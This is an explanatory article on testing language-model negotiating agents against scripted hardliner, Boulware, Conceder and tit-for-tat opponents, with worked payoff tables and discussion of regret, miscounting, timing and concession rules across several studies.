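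The rest of the study shows that "tough" is a very bad way to bargain, although the results so far might suggest the opposite. To see why, we need to know how Smithline and colleagues ranked their agents.

The researchers built what they call a meta-game, in which each move is the choice of a whole strategy, here the agent to send to the negotiation. They had the agents play each other and put the average payoffs for each pairing in a table. They then looked for a mix of agents that forms an equilibrium of that table. An agent's regret here is how far its payoff against that mix falls short of the equilibrium payoff.

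Averages from a limited number of negotiations are uncertain, so the researchers used bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every figure from each sample. The spread of the recalculated figures indicates how uncertain the original ones are.

An invented example with three strategies shows what regret does and doesn't measure. Two agents divide 100, and each has an outside option of 20. Tough demands 90 and never lowers its demand. Yielding accepts any offer. Firm splits evenly with anyone willing but leaves if the offer is below 20. Each row of the table gives one strategy's payoffs.

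| | Against Tough | Against Yielding | Against Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Yielding | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm | 20 | 50 | 50 |

If everyone plays Firm, each agent earns 50 and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Tough would earn only 20 in that population, a regret of 30. Tough does very well against Yielding, but Yielding would have to make up more than about 43 per cent of the population for Tough to beat an even split.

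Against the equilibrium mix, the real "tough" did far worse than the best available choice, with a regret of 49.5, while o3-mini did almost as well as that choice, with a regret of 0.84. Smithline and colleagues also compared the agents on total welfare and on envy-freeness, which holds when neither side would rather have the other's items. They found that o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of the two and were the hardest to exploit. The "tough" script is useful for finding weak opponents but poor at almost everything else. HardHeaded's victory in the 2011 tournament similarly depended on its rivals.

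Yielding's regret in the invented example is zero, the same as Firm's. In a population without Tough, it does as well as any other strategy and never has occasion to accept 10 when it could have had 20. Regret at an equilibrium ignores whatever an agent would lose to strategies outside the equilibrium mix. A low figure for o3-mini is therefore weaker evidence than a low loss to "tough" itself would be, since an agent could have low regret and still do badly against a seller that refuses to move.

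### Accommodation or miscounting

Smithline and colleagues describe the models' behaviour against "tough" as excessive accommodation, which suggests that the models understood the offer and gave way, either to be agreeable or because the other side's firmness wore them down. But in the transcript that the paper prints, the model miscounts the items it would receive.

Suppose an agent values a book at 10, a hat at 20 and a lamp at 40, and has an outside option worth 30. The opponent offers it the book and keeps the hat and the lamp. Accepting earns the agent 10, so it should leave. An agent that gets the allocation backwards expects to receive the hat and the lamp, worth 60, and accepts. It ends up 20 worse off than if it had left, without intending to accommodate the opponent. If the opponent values the hat and the lamp at 50 together and has no outside option, an altruist that gives the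 opponent's payoff more than 0.4 times the weight of its own would accept the same offer on purpose.

One transcript can't show how often each of these happened. But the frequency of the bad acceptances casts doubt on the idea that "tough" wore the models down. If half of an agent's turns ended in a bad acceptance, and each negotiation contains at most one, the agent took no more than two turns per negotiation on average. Many models must have given in at or near the first offer, before they had seen enough of the opponent to know it was tough.

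Miscounting would also be easier to see against "tough" than against other opponents. A model that sometimes misreads offers loses little against a generous partner, since most offers it accepts by mistake are worth accepting anyway. Against an opponent that offers one item, nearly every careless acceptance leaves the model with a bad deal. A high error rate against "tough" could therefore come from a general weakness in reading offers rather than from the opponent's firmness. To show that firmness itself makes a model give way, an evaluator would need to present the same poor offer from an opponent that has been making concessions and compare the results.

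The reasoning variant's lower rate fits a problem with counting, because extra reasoning should help a model work through the items one by one. The finding that more strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes also fits, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because guidance on how to bargain well would lead both a confused model and a generous one to accept fewer bad offers. The confused model would bargain better, and the generous one would learn that its principal, the person or firm it acts for, wants it to keep more. A better check would be to have the model state, before it decides, which items it would receive and what they are worth to it. If it gets both right and still accepts less than its outside option, miscounting can't explain the decision.

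Misreading seems the better explanation on the published evidence, though part of the behaviour may have been deliberate. The evidence doesn't support using the surrender rate to measure how accommodating a model is.

The results for o3-mini point the same way. By its own valuation of the items, it gave away more than any other agent, but its regret was still almost zero. If giving things away were the weakness, o3-mini should have ranked near the bottom.

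An agent can have good selfish reasons to give items away in this game, because delay reduces the value of a deal and a generous offer is more likely to be accepted at once. In the example with three items, suppose the agent proposes to keep only the lamp and the opponent agrees immediately. The agent gets 40 and gives up items it valued at 30. If it instead holds out for the hat as well and wins it four rounds later, discounting at 10 per cent a round cuts the 60 to 39.4, slightly less than it would have got from the generous offer. It is unclear whether o3-mini made its concessions for this reason, but its low regret shows that it lost little by making them against these opponents. It was generous in the items it handed over without being very exploitable as measured by regret.

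### What newer models do

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The scores show how that generation behaved and shouldn't be the basis for choosing a negotiating agent today. Researchers have tested few newer models against a plain hardliner, so most of the recent evidence on the question is indirect.

Stronger models accept deals worse than no deal much less often than weaker ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models. Both sides would earn nothing without a deal and were told to reject any contract that would lose them money. In the baseline group (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B), 19.2 per cent of negotiations still ended in such a contract. The figure was 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and 0.0 per cent for the flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max).

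The baseline figure likely reflects a miscalculation rather than a preference for sharing, which the instruction makes unlikely. The buyer resells each unit at 60 and doesn't know exactly how many it will sell. Suppose demand follows a normal curve with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10. A buyer that orders 80 will sell about 76 on average, for revenue of about 4,560, because it runs out when demand is high and has stock left over when demand is low. A model that multiplies 60 by 80 to get 4,800 and agrees to pay 4,700 will lose about 140 on average.

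The same study shows that a model can avoid this error and still give a lot away. Qwen3-Max signed no loss-making contracts, yet it kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to flagship models from other companies. These opponents could change their offers, so a firmer seller might have got more. A surrender test with "tough" would not have revealed this weakness, because Qwen3-Max might have quickly accepted an offer slightly better than no deal, and against a hardliner that would have been the right choice.

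Item-division games with newer models also suggest that the main risk to a model has shifted from making blunders to being outplayed. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games, including an item-allocation game, with over 30 models. More capable models increased the joint gains and also extracted more from weaker opponents. Extra reasoning during play did not reliably improve results, in contrast with the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning variant. Both findings could hold if reasoning mainly prevents gross errors, because a model that no longer makes them gains less from thinking longer.

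Generosity was also distinct from weakness in a broader comparison. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. Yet the more cooperative models did not reliably ask for less in bargaining. When different models met, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are separate traits.

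In his own figures, the two traits may be loosely related within some companies' models, even if they are unrelated across all 25. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative in the study, asked for 32 to 41 per cent in games where both sides name their share at the same time, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more.

Deliberate sharing also remains a possible explanation for newer Claude models because Affonso reports that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer reward it. A player who cooperates in that round gives up 2 points to give the other 3 if the other also cooperates, or gives up 1 to give the other 4 if the other defects. An altruist would cooperate in both cases if its weight on the other's payoff were above two thirds. A buyer with that weight and an outside option of 20 would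 knowingly accept the hardliner's price of 95, since a weight of 0.27 is enough. Affonso cautions that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game, but a player doesn't need backward reasoning to see that defecting earns more points in the last round. Still, a ten-round matrix game differs from a price negotiation, so a weight inferred from one should be tested before it is applied to the other.

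Some researchers now have another language model play the hardliner instead of using a script. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations among several parties, tells a model that it is a hard bargainer, that pressure doesn't move it and that it has ended past negotiations with no deal. The prompt also includes the line "a bearable deal beats ending at your floor" and leaves the model to judge when to settle. This opponent is more realistic than a program that repeats one number, but it prevents the exact measurement of the agent's loss that scripts were meant to allow.

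A test can also make the agent's motive irrelevant by having the customer define in advance what counts as giving in. In one example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the agent represents a customer who is considering software at 36,000 dollars a year. A sales representative offers a 20 per cent discount that expires at midnight. The customer has told the agent not to sign that night, shorten a 30-day security review or reveal the customer's alternative, and has said it can let the discount lapse. An agent that signs or partly commits fails, whether it did so out of sympathy for the representative or because it lost track of its instructions. However, the score measures only obedience. If the discount applies to the full price, an agent that passes gives up a saving of 7,200 dollars a year, and whether that was a good bargain depends on what the security review is worth.

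## What do Boulware and Conceder opponents show about timing and restraint?

Boulware and Conceder sellers both lower their price to cost by the deadline. The Conceder makes its biggest cuts early, and the Boulware makes nearly all of its cuts in the last few rounds. The buyer's main decision is therefore when to accept, whereas a buyer that knows a hardliner's script gains nothing by waiting, because the price never moves. The right moment to accept differs between Boulware and Conceder, so running an agent against both can show whether it responds to the price or only to the round number.

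### The concession formula

In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, defined both scripts with a single formula. For a seller whose price runs from 100 down to a cost of 40 over T rounds, it gives

price in round t = 40 + 60 × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

The fraction t/T is the share of the time that has passed, and β sets how quickly the seller concedes. The price falls in a straight line when β = 1. The seller is a Boulware when β is below 1 and a Conceder when β is above 1. The original formula also has a constant for the size of the opening concession, which is zero here.

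The name Boulware comes from Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one firm offer. Faratin and colleagues note that the tactic assumes a narrow price range, so that the last offer is close to the first. But with a range as wide as 40 to 100, a Boulware seller gives up about 40 of the 60 it can concede in the last two rounds.

The table uses ten rounds, with β = 2 for the Conceder and β = 0.2 for the Boulware opponent, the same values Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues used. The seller accepts no counter-offer below its current price, and the buyer's gains shrink by 10 per cent a round, counted from round one.

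| Round | Conceder asks | Buyer's gain | Boulware asks | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 24.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 67.1 | 26.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 99.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 57.6 | 27.8 | 98.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 53.5 | 27.4 | 95.3 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 49.8 | 26.7 | 89.9 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 80.3 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 43.1 | 24.5 | 64.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 23.2 | 40.0 | 23.2 |

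Papers define the exponent in opposite ways, so the definition is worth checking before comparing results. Chang follows the 1998 convention. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, write the same power law with an exponent of 1/e, but they call opponents with e below 1 conceders and those with e above 1 Boulware. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, use β for the buyer's tactics but describe one of their sellers by the power itself, t^5, which is equivalent to β = 0.2.

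A verbal description of a program's concession timing can contradict its formula. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of freight-bargaining programs, one of which has an acceptance threshold containing the factor (1 − t/T)^γ, with γ above 1. The paper describes this as falling slowly at first and quickly near the end, but it does the reverse. With γ = 2, three quarters of the fall happens in the first half of the negotiation.

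Such a mix-up would ruin a test. If a programmer entered β = 5 in the 1998 formula when the plan called for 0.2, the buyer's best reply would be to accept in round two for a gain of 39.1. A buyer that waited until round ten, as it should against a Boulware, would lose 15.9. The easiest check is to calculate the price halfway through the negotiation, because a Boulware's price will have barely moved by then.

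### When to accept

Without discounting, the buyer does best against both scripts by waiting until round ten and paying 40, because the price falls every round and there is no penalty for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the buyer benefits from waiting another round only if the undiscounted gain grows by more than 11.1 per cent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.111).

The undiscounted gain in round t is 60 × (t/10)^(1/β). Against the Conceder, it grows by 11.8 per cent from round four to round five, from 37.9 to 42.4, but by only 9.5 per cent from round five to round six. The buyer should therefore accept in round five, for a discounted gain of 42.4 × 0.9^4 = 27.8. Against the Boulware, the smallest growth between rounds is 69 per cent, from round nine to round ten, so the buyer should wait until round ten, for a discounted gain of 60 × 0.9^9 = 23.2.

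With ten rounds and a 10 per cent discount, waiting for the last round is the best reply to every script with β below 1. This is a coincidence of the numbers. The step from round nine to round ten multiplies the gain by (10/9)^(1/β) and the discount multiplies it by 9/10, so the product is above 1 whenever β is below 1. With a heavier discount, the best reply to a mild Boulware would be to stop earlier.

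A buyer facing the Conceder can accept anywhere from round three to round seven and lose no more than 1.2, while a buyer facing the Boulware loses 8.0 by accepting just one round early. A small loss against a Conceder is therefore weak evidence of good timing.

The acceptance rule also changes the answer. *Studying the Impact of Negotiation Environments on Negotiation Teams' Performance* (Sánchez-Anguix, Julián and colleagues, 2016) uses an opponent with the same acceptance rule as the price-cutting seller. This rule lets the buyer get each price a round early. The buyer should therefore offer 57.6 in round four against the Conceder, for a gain of 30.9, and 40 in round nine against the Boulware, for a gain of 25.8.

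Each side also had its own deadline in both the 1998 experiments and those of Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues. A buyer that has to leave after round eight can get no better price than 80.3 from the Boulware opponent, for a gain of 9.4. If the evaluator scores it against the full ten rounds, the buyer will appear to have lost 13.8 through impatience.

A buyer that doesn't know the script faces a harder problem, because a Boulware looks almost exactly like a hardliner for the first half of the negotiation. But that hardly justifies paying 98, because the buyer has very little to lose by waiting while the price is so high. Suppose that in round five the buyer thinks the seller is either this Boulware or a hardliner that will stay at 98.1. Accepting now earns 1.2. Waiting until round ten earns 23.2 from the Boulware or 0.7 from the hardliner, so waiting is better if the chance of a Boulware is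 above about 2 per cent.

When a negotiation covers several issues, many contracts may meet the seller's demand in a given round. The scripted seller in Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues' work picks the one most similar to the last offer it received. The buyer's offers therefore influence which contract comes back, so playing well against this script requires well-chosen offers as well as patience.

### What the 1998 experiments found

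Faratin and colleagues tested how well the tactics themselves perform by having nine groups of them bargain over a price. Every group met every other in 200 randomly generated settings. Three groups depended on time (Boulware, Linear and Conceder), three on resources such as the length of the negotiation so far, and three on the other side's behaviour. A failed negotiation scored zero.

Boulware was expected to score highest when deadlines were long, since it gives away the least. It got good prices when it reached a deal, but it reached significantly fewer deals than the other tactics. Linear and two resource-based tactics that also concede steadily did best on average, beating a simple benchmark in which both sides reveal their true limits and split the difference. Conceder and a similarly soft tactic did worst, because they made many deals at poor prices.

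A tax on every message moved Conceder ahead of Boulware, which had used the most messages. Conceder also did better than Boulware when deadlines were short, and it was the only tactic whose rate of agreement stayed near its long-deadline level. Linear remained the best choice.

These are averages over a particular population of programs, as Faratin and colleagues say in explaining why their prediction failed. A tactic can do well on average and still be a bad reply to one opponent. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 46 in round one and raises this limit by 6 each round until it reaches 100. It accepts the Conceder's 62.1 in round four and loses only 0.2. Against the Boulware, it accepts 80.3 in round eight and loses 13.8, because its limit keeps rising even though the seller is about to halve its price.

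### Running the same buyer against both

The two scripts are most useful as a pair. Suppose one buyer accepts as soon as the split is about even, which in the running example means a price of 70 or less, and another always accepts in round three. Against the Conceder, both accept 67.1 in round three, so their results are identical. Against the Boulware, the first price below 70 comes in round nine, so the first buyer waits and pays 64.6, while the second pays 99.9 in round three.

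| How the buyer decides | Against the Conceder | Against the Boulware | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Round 5, at 57.6 | Round 10, at 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Accepts the first price of 70 or less | Round 3, at 67.1 | Round 9, at 64.6 | 1.2 and 8.0 |
| Accepts in round three | Round 3, at 67.1 | Round 3, at 99.9 | 1.2 and 23.1 |
| Raises its limit by 6 a round | Round 4, at 62.1 | Round 8, at 80.3 | 0.2 and 13.8 |
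| Waits for the last round | Round 10, at 40 | Round 10, at 40 | 4.6 and 0 |

A buyer probably has a target split if it accepts at similar prices in different rounds, and poor timing if it accepts in the same round at very different prices. The exception is a buyer that always waits for the end, since its price and its round are both constant. It scores perfectly against the Boulware, but its loss of 4.6 against the Conceder shows that it ignores what it loses by waiting. The test needs discounting because waiting for the end would otherwise be right against both scripts.

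Altruism wouldn't produce the constant price, because no altruist that gives the seller's gain a fixed weight would choose round nine. An altruist that values the seller's gain at between 0.18 and 0.31 of its own would accept in round three against the Conceder, but would wait until round ten against the Boulware because the earlier prices are too high for it. An altruist with a weight above about 0.39 would pay 100 in round one to spare both sides the delay.

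Inequity aversion fits only in a narrow range. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, b is the weight the buyer puts on being ahead of the seller. If b is between about 0.43 and 0.5, the buyer should accept 67.1 in round three and 64.6 in round nine. Above 0.5, it would offer 70 in those rounds to make the split exactly equal. Between 0.15 and 0.43, it would accept in round three against the Conceder but hold out for 40 against the Boulware, because it would give up more by taking a nearly even split in round nine than the evenness is worth to it. So a constant price is a sign of a target split, but a changing price doesn't rule out a mild dislike of inequality.

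Accepting in round three against both opponents is harder to explain as a preference. An inequity-averse buyer would never pay 99.9 when it knows that a more even price is coming, and the weights that make an altruist accept in round three against the Conceder make it wait against the Boulware. A stronger dislike of delay doesn't explain it either. Accepting in round three is right against the Conceder if the buyer's gains shrink by 13 to 18 per cent a round, but against the Boulware they would have to shrink by 76 to 87 per cent. If the buyer knew the schedules and the discount, it failed to use them.

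The buyer might also accept 99.9 because its principal told it to close within three rounds. The evaluator should read the buyer's instructions before judging that it timed the deal poorly.

### Why an even price may not mean a wish to share

A buyer can aim for an even split only if it knows that the seller's cost is 40. Otherwise, it may have picked 70 for another reason, such as wanting 30 per cent off the 100 it was willing to pay.

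The human data that Shah and colleagues use as a comparison show how this can happen. Buyers and sellers bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Neither knew the other's limit, so they could not have calculated the midpoint, but the median deal was there, at $230,000. They may have reached it by trading concessions, or because $230,000 seemed a sensible round number.

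Even a buyer that knows the seller's cost may split evenly out of habit, or because an equal division is a focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out. A language model could have picked up the habit from equal splits in its training text. A preference for even splits should at least respond to the seller's cost, which the evaluator can test by telling the buyer that the cost is 30 and leaving the price schedule unchanged. The even price falls to 65, so a buyer that cares about the split should now wait until round four against the Conceder, while a buyer with 70 in mind will still accept in round three. A cost of 20 would be a bad choice because the even price would be 60, and a buyer that cares about the split would accept in rounds five and ten, just like a self-interested one.

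The jumps between prices also prevent the pair of opponents from pinpointing an agent's target. Any target from 67.1 up to just under 73.2 produces the same two decisions as a target of 70. More rounds would narrow the range.

Opening prices can distort the comparison too, since the Conceder starts at 81 and the Boulware at 100. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening anchors strongly influenced the final agreements of language models, more than what the issues were worth to them. A model that pays more to the Boulware may therefore be reacting to the higher opening rather than mistiming its acceptance. An evaluator can remove this difference by starting the clock at zero, so both sellers open at 100 and reach 40 in round ten. The best round to accept against the Conceder becomes round six, and the buyer that wants a price of 70 or less accepts 65.4 from the Conceder in round four and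 66.7 from the Boulware in round nine.

### Programs that recognise the schedule

Some negotiating programs try to identify the opponent's schedule and adjust to it. One is ChargingBoul, which finished second for individual payoff in ANAC's 2022 main league, 0.001 behind the winner. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes the method.

ChargingBoul meets the same opponent repeatedly and classifies it after each negotiation. It splits the list of offers it received in half and counts the different offers in each half. As long as the later half has more, it splits that half again. If this happens five or more times, the opponent saved its new offers for roughly the last thirtieth of the time, and ChargingBoul labels it a Boulware. Otherwise, it runs a similar procedure on how good the offers were. It labels the opponent a Conceder if the offers kept improving through at least three splits,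 and a hardliner if they didn't.

Against a Boulware opponent, ChargingBoul delays its own concessions to match in the next negotiation, and near the deadline it lowers the minimum it will accept. It makes no extra concessions to a hardliner. Shymanski reasons that hardliners do well only by exploiting agents that give in, so in a tournament, failing to reach a deal hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul. Refusing to concede more scores lower than the best reply would, but the program is neither unskilled nor spiteful. It was built for a contest that ranks agents, and keeping a rival's score down helps its rank.

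The classification also depends on long negotiations. In the ten-round example, ChargingBoul would label both sellers Conceders, because ten offers are too few for five successful splits and both sellers' offers keep improving. An agent designed for hundreds of quick offers could therefore do badly in a short test for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

It is unclear how much the classification helped. ChargingBoul came first, with an average of 0.742, when the organisers reran the tournament with a corrected version of a faulty entrant. It also came first when all the agents had their learning switched off, so its default behaviour, a late-conceding schedule equivalent to β = 0.1, was evidently strong without any knowledge of the opponent.

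### How language models concede

Shah and colleagues measured the shape of language models' concessions in the house negotiation. Four small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) each played 100 negotiations against a copy of itself. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used it to calculate burstiness, which is how sharply a negotiator concedes at its fastest, and rigidity, which is the share of the negotiation outside that burst.

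The human buyers conceded in a short burst and otherwise held firm, with a rigidity of 0.64 in conversation. The model buyers' rigidity was lower, ranging from 0.39 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini. The median deal was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

Neither burstiness nor rigidity shows when a buyer made its concessions. A Conceder that makes its concessions in the first round and a Boulware that makes them in the last can score the same on both. The curve also has four adjustable parameters, and a typical negotiation lasted only five or six turns, so the curve could fit almost any sequence of offers.

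Self-play is weaker evidence about bargaining skill than play against a script. When GPT-4.1-mini sells the house to itself for 225,000, the buyer gets the best possible price and the seller gets the worst. Neither side follows a known rule, so we can't tell whether the buyer bargained well or the seller gave in. A model that concedes early may also be responding to early concessions from the copy it is playing against.

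The prompts weaken the result further. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print, which are for variants where one side had more bargaining power, give the buyer a target of 225,000. Shah and colleagues interpret the buyers' habit of opening at that price as a failure to judge the situation, but a buyer that opens at its target and sticks to it may just be following instructions.

The variants are better evidence of poor judgement. When the prompt described the house and nearby sales, GPT-4.1-nano's median deal was 235,000 whether the buyer had good alternatives or was desperate to move. GPT-4.1-mini settled between 230,000 and 233,800 in all six variants with the description and at 225,000 in all six without it. The description changed the price more than bargaining power did. The study's claim that better models don't negotiate better rests on these four small models, all since replaced.

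Direct tests of language models against Boulware and Conceder scripts seem to be rare. The closest from 2026 is a freight study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS 20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, acted as a broker hiring trucks and five scripted carriers set the prices. One carrier, the "Deadline Exploiter", follows the same curve as the Boulware in the table. The model received the round number and an instruction about the deadline. Over 3,375 negotiations, its savings and agreement rate were similar to those of the researchers' formula, which raises the broker's offers on a timetable and adjusts the speed to the price range.

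This shows that the model bargained about as well as a sensible formula, but not how much either lost. A buyer that raises its limit on a timetable can do badly against a Boulware opponent, as the straight-line buyer did above. Measuring the loss would require computing the best reply to each carrier and comparing both buyers' results with it.

A small addition to a carrier's script can also reverse the best reply. The "Hardliner" carrier lowers its price on a curve equivalent to β = 1/3, though it walks out if the broker hasn't covered 60 per cent of the price range by round eight. Waiting quietly for the last round is ideal against a plain Boulware opponent, but here it would end the negotiation without a deal. Unless the agent knows about the walk-out rule, an evaluator can't treat the breakdown as a failure of skill.

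Accepting early isn't always a mistake either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both. An agent that has learned to close deals quickly with such partners would pay the Boulware opponent almost 100.

The tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues contains a clear case of bad timing with a known cause. One of their agents, trained by reinforcement learning to buy freight services, opened at about 94 per cent of the highest price it could pay, and the other side accepted at once. In the balanced market it earned an average of 788 dollars, against 1,039 to 1,125 for the other eight buyers. It had trained with a fixed value for the input that shows how its other negotiations are going, so it never learned to adjust its demands to competition. Its offers would look generous to anyone who saw only the prices.

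The same researchers also tested nine open language models in a smaller market where some opponents were rule-based programs. They compared the models with three programs on the same side of the market rather than with a best reply. As a buyer, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of all, $1,264 against $1,163 for a rule-based program, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the other models did clearly worse than the programs.

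As sellers, four models significantly outscored the rule-based program, including the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which completed a sale on only 2.5 per cent of days. On the researchers' single-GPU machine, it was too slow to meet the 90-second limit and usually forfeited. A day without a sale scored zero, while the rule-based seller lost about 61 dollars a day on average, so the model scored higher by failing to answer, which could be mistaken for restraint by anyone who saw only the scores.

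## What does a tit-for-tat opponent show?

A tit-for-tat seller lowers its price only when the buyer raises its offer, so the buyer can't get a lower price by waiting, as it could with a Boulware or Conceder seller. The script is therefore a good test of how an agent makes concessions, but a poor test of whether it shares on purpose.

### Three ways to copy a concession

Faratin and colleagues defined three copying rules in 1998. For a script that plays the seller, they are:

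relative: next price = last price × (buyer's previous offer ÷ buyer's latest offer)

random absolute: next price = last price − (buyer's latest offer − buyer's previous offer) ± a random amount

averaged: next price = last price × (buyer's offer several rounds ago ÷ buyer's latest offer)

The relative rule copies the other side's concession as a proportion. If the buyer goes from 40 to 50, the ratio of the old offer to the new one is 0.8, so a seller asking 100 drops to 80. The absolute rule copies the amount of money, so the same seller drops to 90. Both rules can copy an older concession instead of the latest one. If any rule gives a price outside the script's range, here 40 to 100, the script uses the nearest limit.

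The random amount is a whole number between zero and a maximum the programmer chooses. Faratin and colleagues added it to help agents escape dead ends. Because the script adds it every round, its effects accumulate, and the final price depends partly on how many rounds the negotiation lasts. The examples below set it to zero.

The averaged rule's name is misleading because its formula applies the buyer's total change over several rounds without dividing by the number of rounds. The seller therefore matches the same concession more than once. In *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, Lee and Chang (2008) describe a buyer who opens at $100 and raises its offer by $10 a round, while the seller opens at $300. The seller drops to $171 by round nine under the relative rule, and to $130 by round seven under the averaged rule with a three-round window. Both offers are below $200, the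 midpoint of the two openings.

None of the rules works until the buyer has made two offers, so the script needs another rule for its first moves. In Lee and Chang's example, the seller cuts its price once, by $10, before it starts copying. In NegMAS's *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*, a ready-made version of the script, the best reply depends on two settings, one for the first concession and one for "kindness", which makes the script concede faster or slower than its opponent.

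### Why the opening offer decides the price

Suppose the seller opens at 100 and the buyer at 40, and each time the buyer raises its offer, the seller lowers its price by the same amount of money. The seller's next price is then always 140 minus the buyer's latest offer, and the two meet at 70.

If the seller copies percentages, the intermediate offers cancel out. A buyer that goes from 40 to 45, then 55, then 60 brings the price to 100 × 40/45 × 45/55 × 55/60, which equals 100 × 40/60. The next price is always 4,000 divided by the latest offer, so the two meet at the square root of 4,000, about 63.2, which is the geometric mean of the openings. Lee and Chang prove the cancellation in general and show that a seller using this rule always reaches the midpoint before the buyer does. Here, when the seller has come down 30 to the midpoint of 70, the buyer has gone up only 17, to about 57.

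The percentage rule favours the buyer even when the buyer is the one copying. A cut of 10 per cent on a price of 100 is worth more money than a rise of 10 per cent on an offer of 40. Before discounting, the same agent would therefore gain 36.8 as the buyer and 23.2 as the seller, and an evaluator might conclude that it bargains well in one role and gives too much away in the other. Faratin and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where buyers did better than sellers with every tactic. The gap shrank when they replaced the copying tactics with timetables, and most of what remained came from the buyer always moving first.

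The size of the buyer's steps changes how long the two sides take to meet, but not the price they meet at. In the table, the seller matches the buyer's concessions in money and accepts a counter-offer at least as good as its own next price. The buyer opens at 40 in round one and raises its offer by the same amount every round.

| Buyer's rise per round | Result | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
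| 30 | 70 in round two | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 15 | 70 in round three | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 70 in round four | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 70 in round seven | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 3 | No deal | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

After opening at 40, the buyer does best by offering 70 in round two. Smaller steps reduce both sides' gains by the same amount, so none of the buyer's loss goes to the seller. The buyer in the fifth row is still at 67 when time runs out, though it could have gained 9.3 by accepting the seller's price of 76 in the last round.

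Offering 70 in round two is also right for nearly every kind of buyer we have considered. A self-interested buyer can't get a lower price after opening at 40, and an inequity-averse buyer gets an equal split. An altruist also prefers 70 unless it weighs the seller's gain at more than about 0.82 of its own, in which case it would rather pay 100 in round one and avoid the delay. A deal at 70 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the buyer wants to share, though a buyer can still transfer money to the seller by offering 80, which the script accepts, or by taking an early asking price.

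The opening offer has a large effect. Against the money rule, a buyer that opens at 60 instead of 40 meets the seller at 80. It may have opened high out of generosity, or because it thought a low offer would end the talks. A buyer that knows the rule should open as low as it can. If it opens at 0 and then offers 50, the seller accepts in round two and the buyer gains 45. The percentage rule is even easier to exploit. If the buyer opens at 16 and then offers 40, it has multiplied its offer by 2.5, so the seller drops to its cost of 40 and the buyer gains 54.

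Lee and Chang warn that exaggerated openings weaken all three rules. An evaluator should therefore either fix the buyer's opening or count it as one of the buyer's decisions. A buyer that opens at 40 and then plays perfectly against the money rule has a loss of zero if the opening is fixed and 18 if it counts as a decision.

### Starting, noticing and stopping

Tit-for-tat tests whether an agent will make the first concession. If the buyer keeps offering 40, a strict tit-for-tat seller keeps asking for 100 until time runs out, and both sides lose the 27 they could have had. A self-interested, altruistic or inequity-averse buyer would prefer an even deal to no deal, so none of these motives explains the deadlock if the buyer knows the seller's rule. A buyer that doesn't know the rule may be waiting for the seller to concede first, but a small trial concession would cost it very little.

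An agent also has to notice that the seller is matching its concessions. Suppose the buyer offers 45 in round two and sees the price fall to 95. If it works out the rule and offers 70 in round three, it gains 24.3, which is 2.7 less than if it had known the rule from the start. A buyer that keeps adding 5 a round gains only 15.9, even though it had the same information by round three. One example doesn't prove a rule, though, and a cautious buyer might reasonably test it once more with a different step.

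A seller that lowers its price on a fixed schedule can produce the same falling price as one that copies the buyer's concessions. To check whether an agent is responding to reciprocity, an evaluator can record the copying seller's prices in one negotiation and replay them in another, where the buyer's offers no longer affect them. An agent could detect the difference by varying the size of its concessions. If it behaves the same way in both negotiations, it is probably following the price and ignoring the connection with its own offers.

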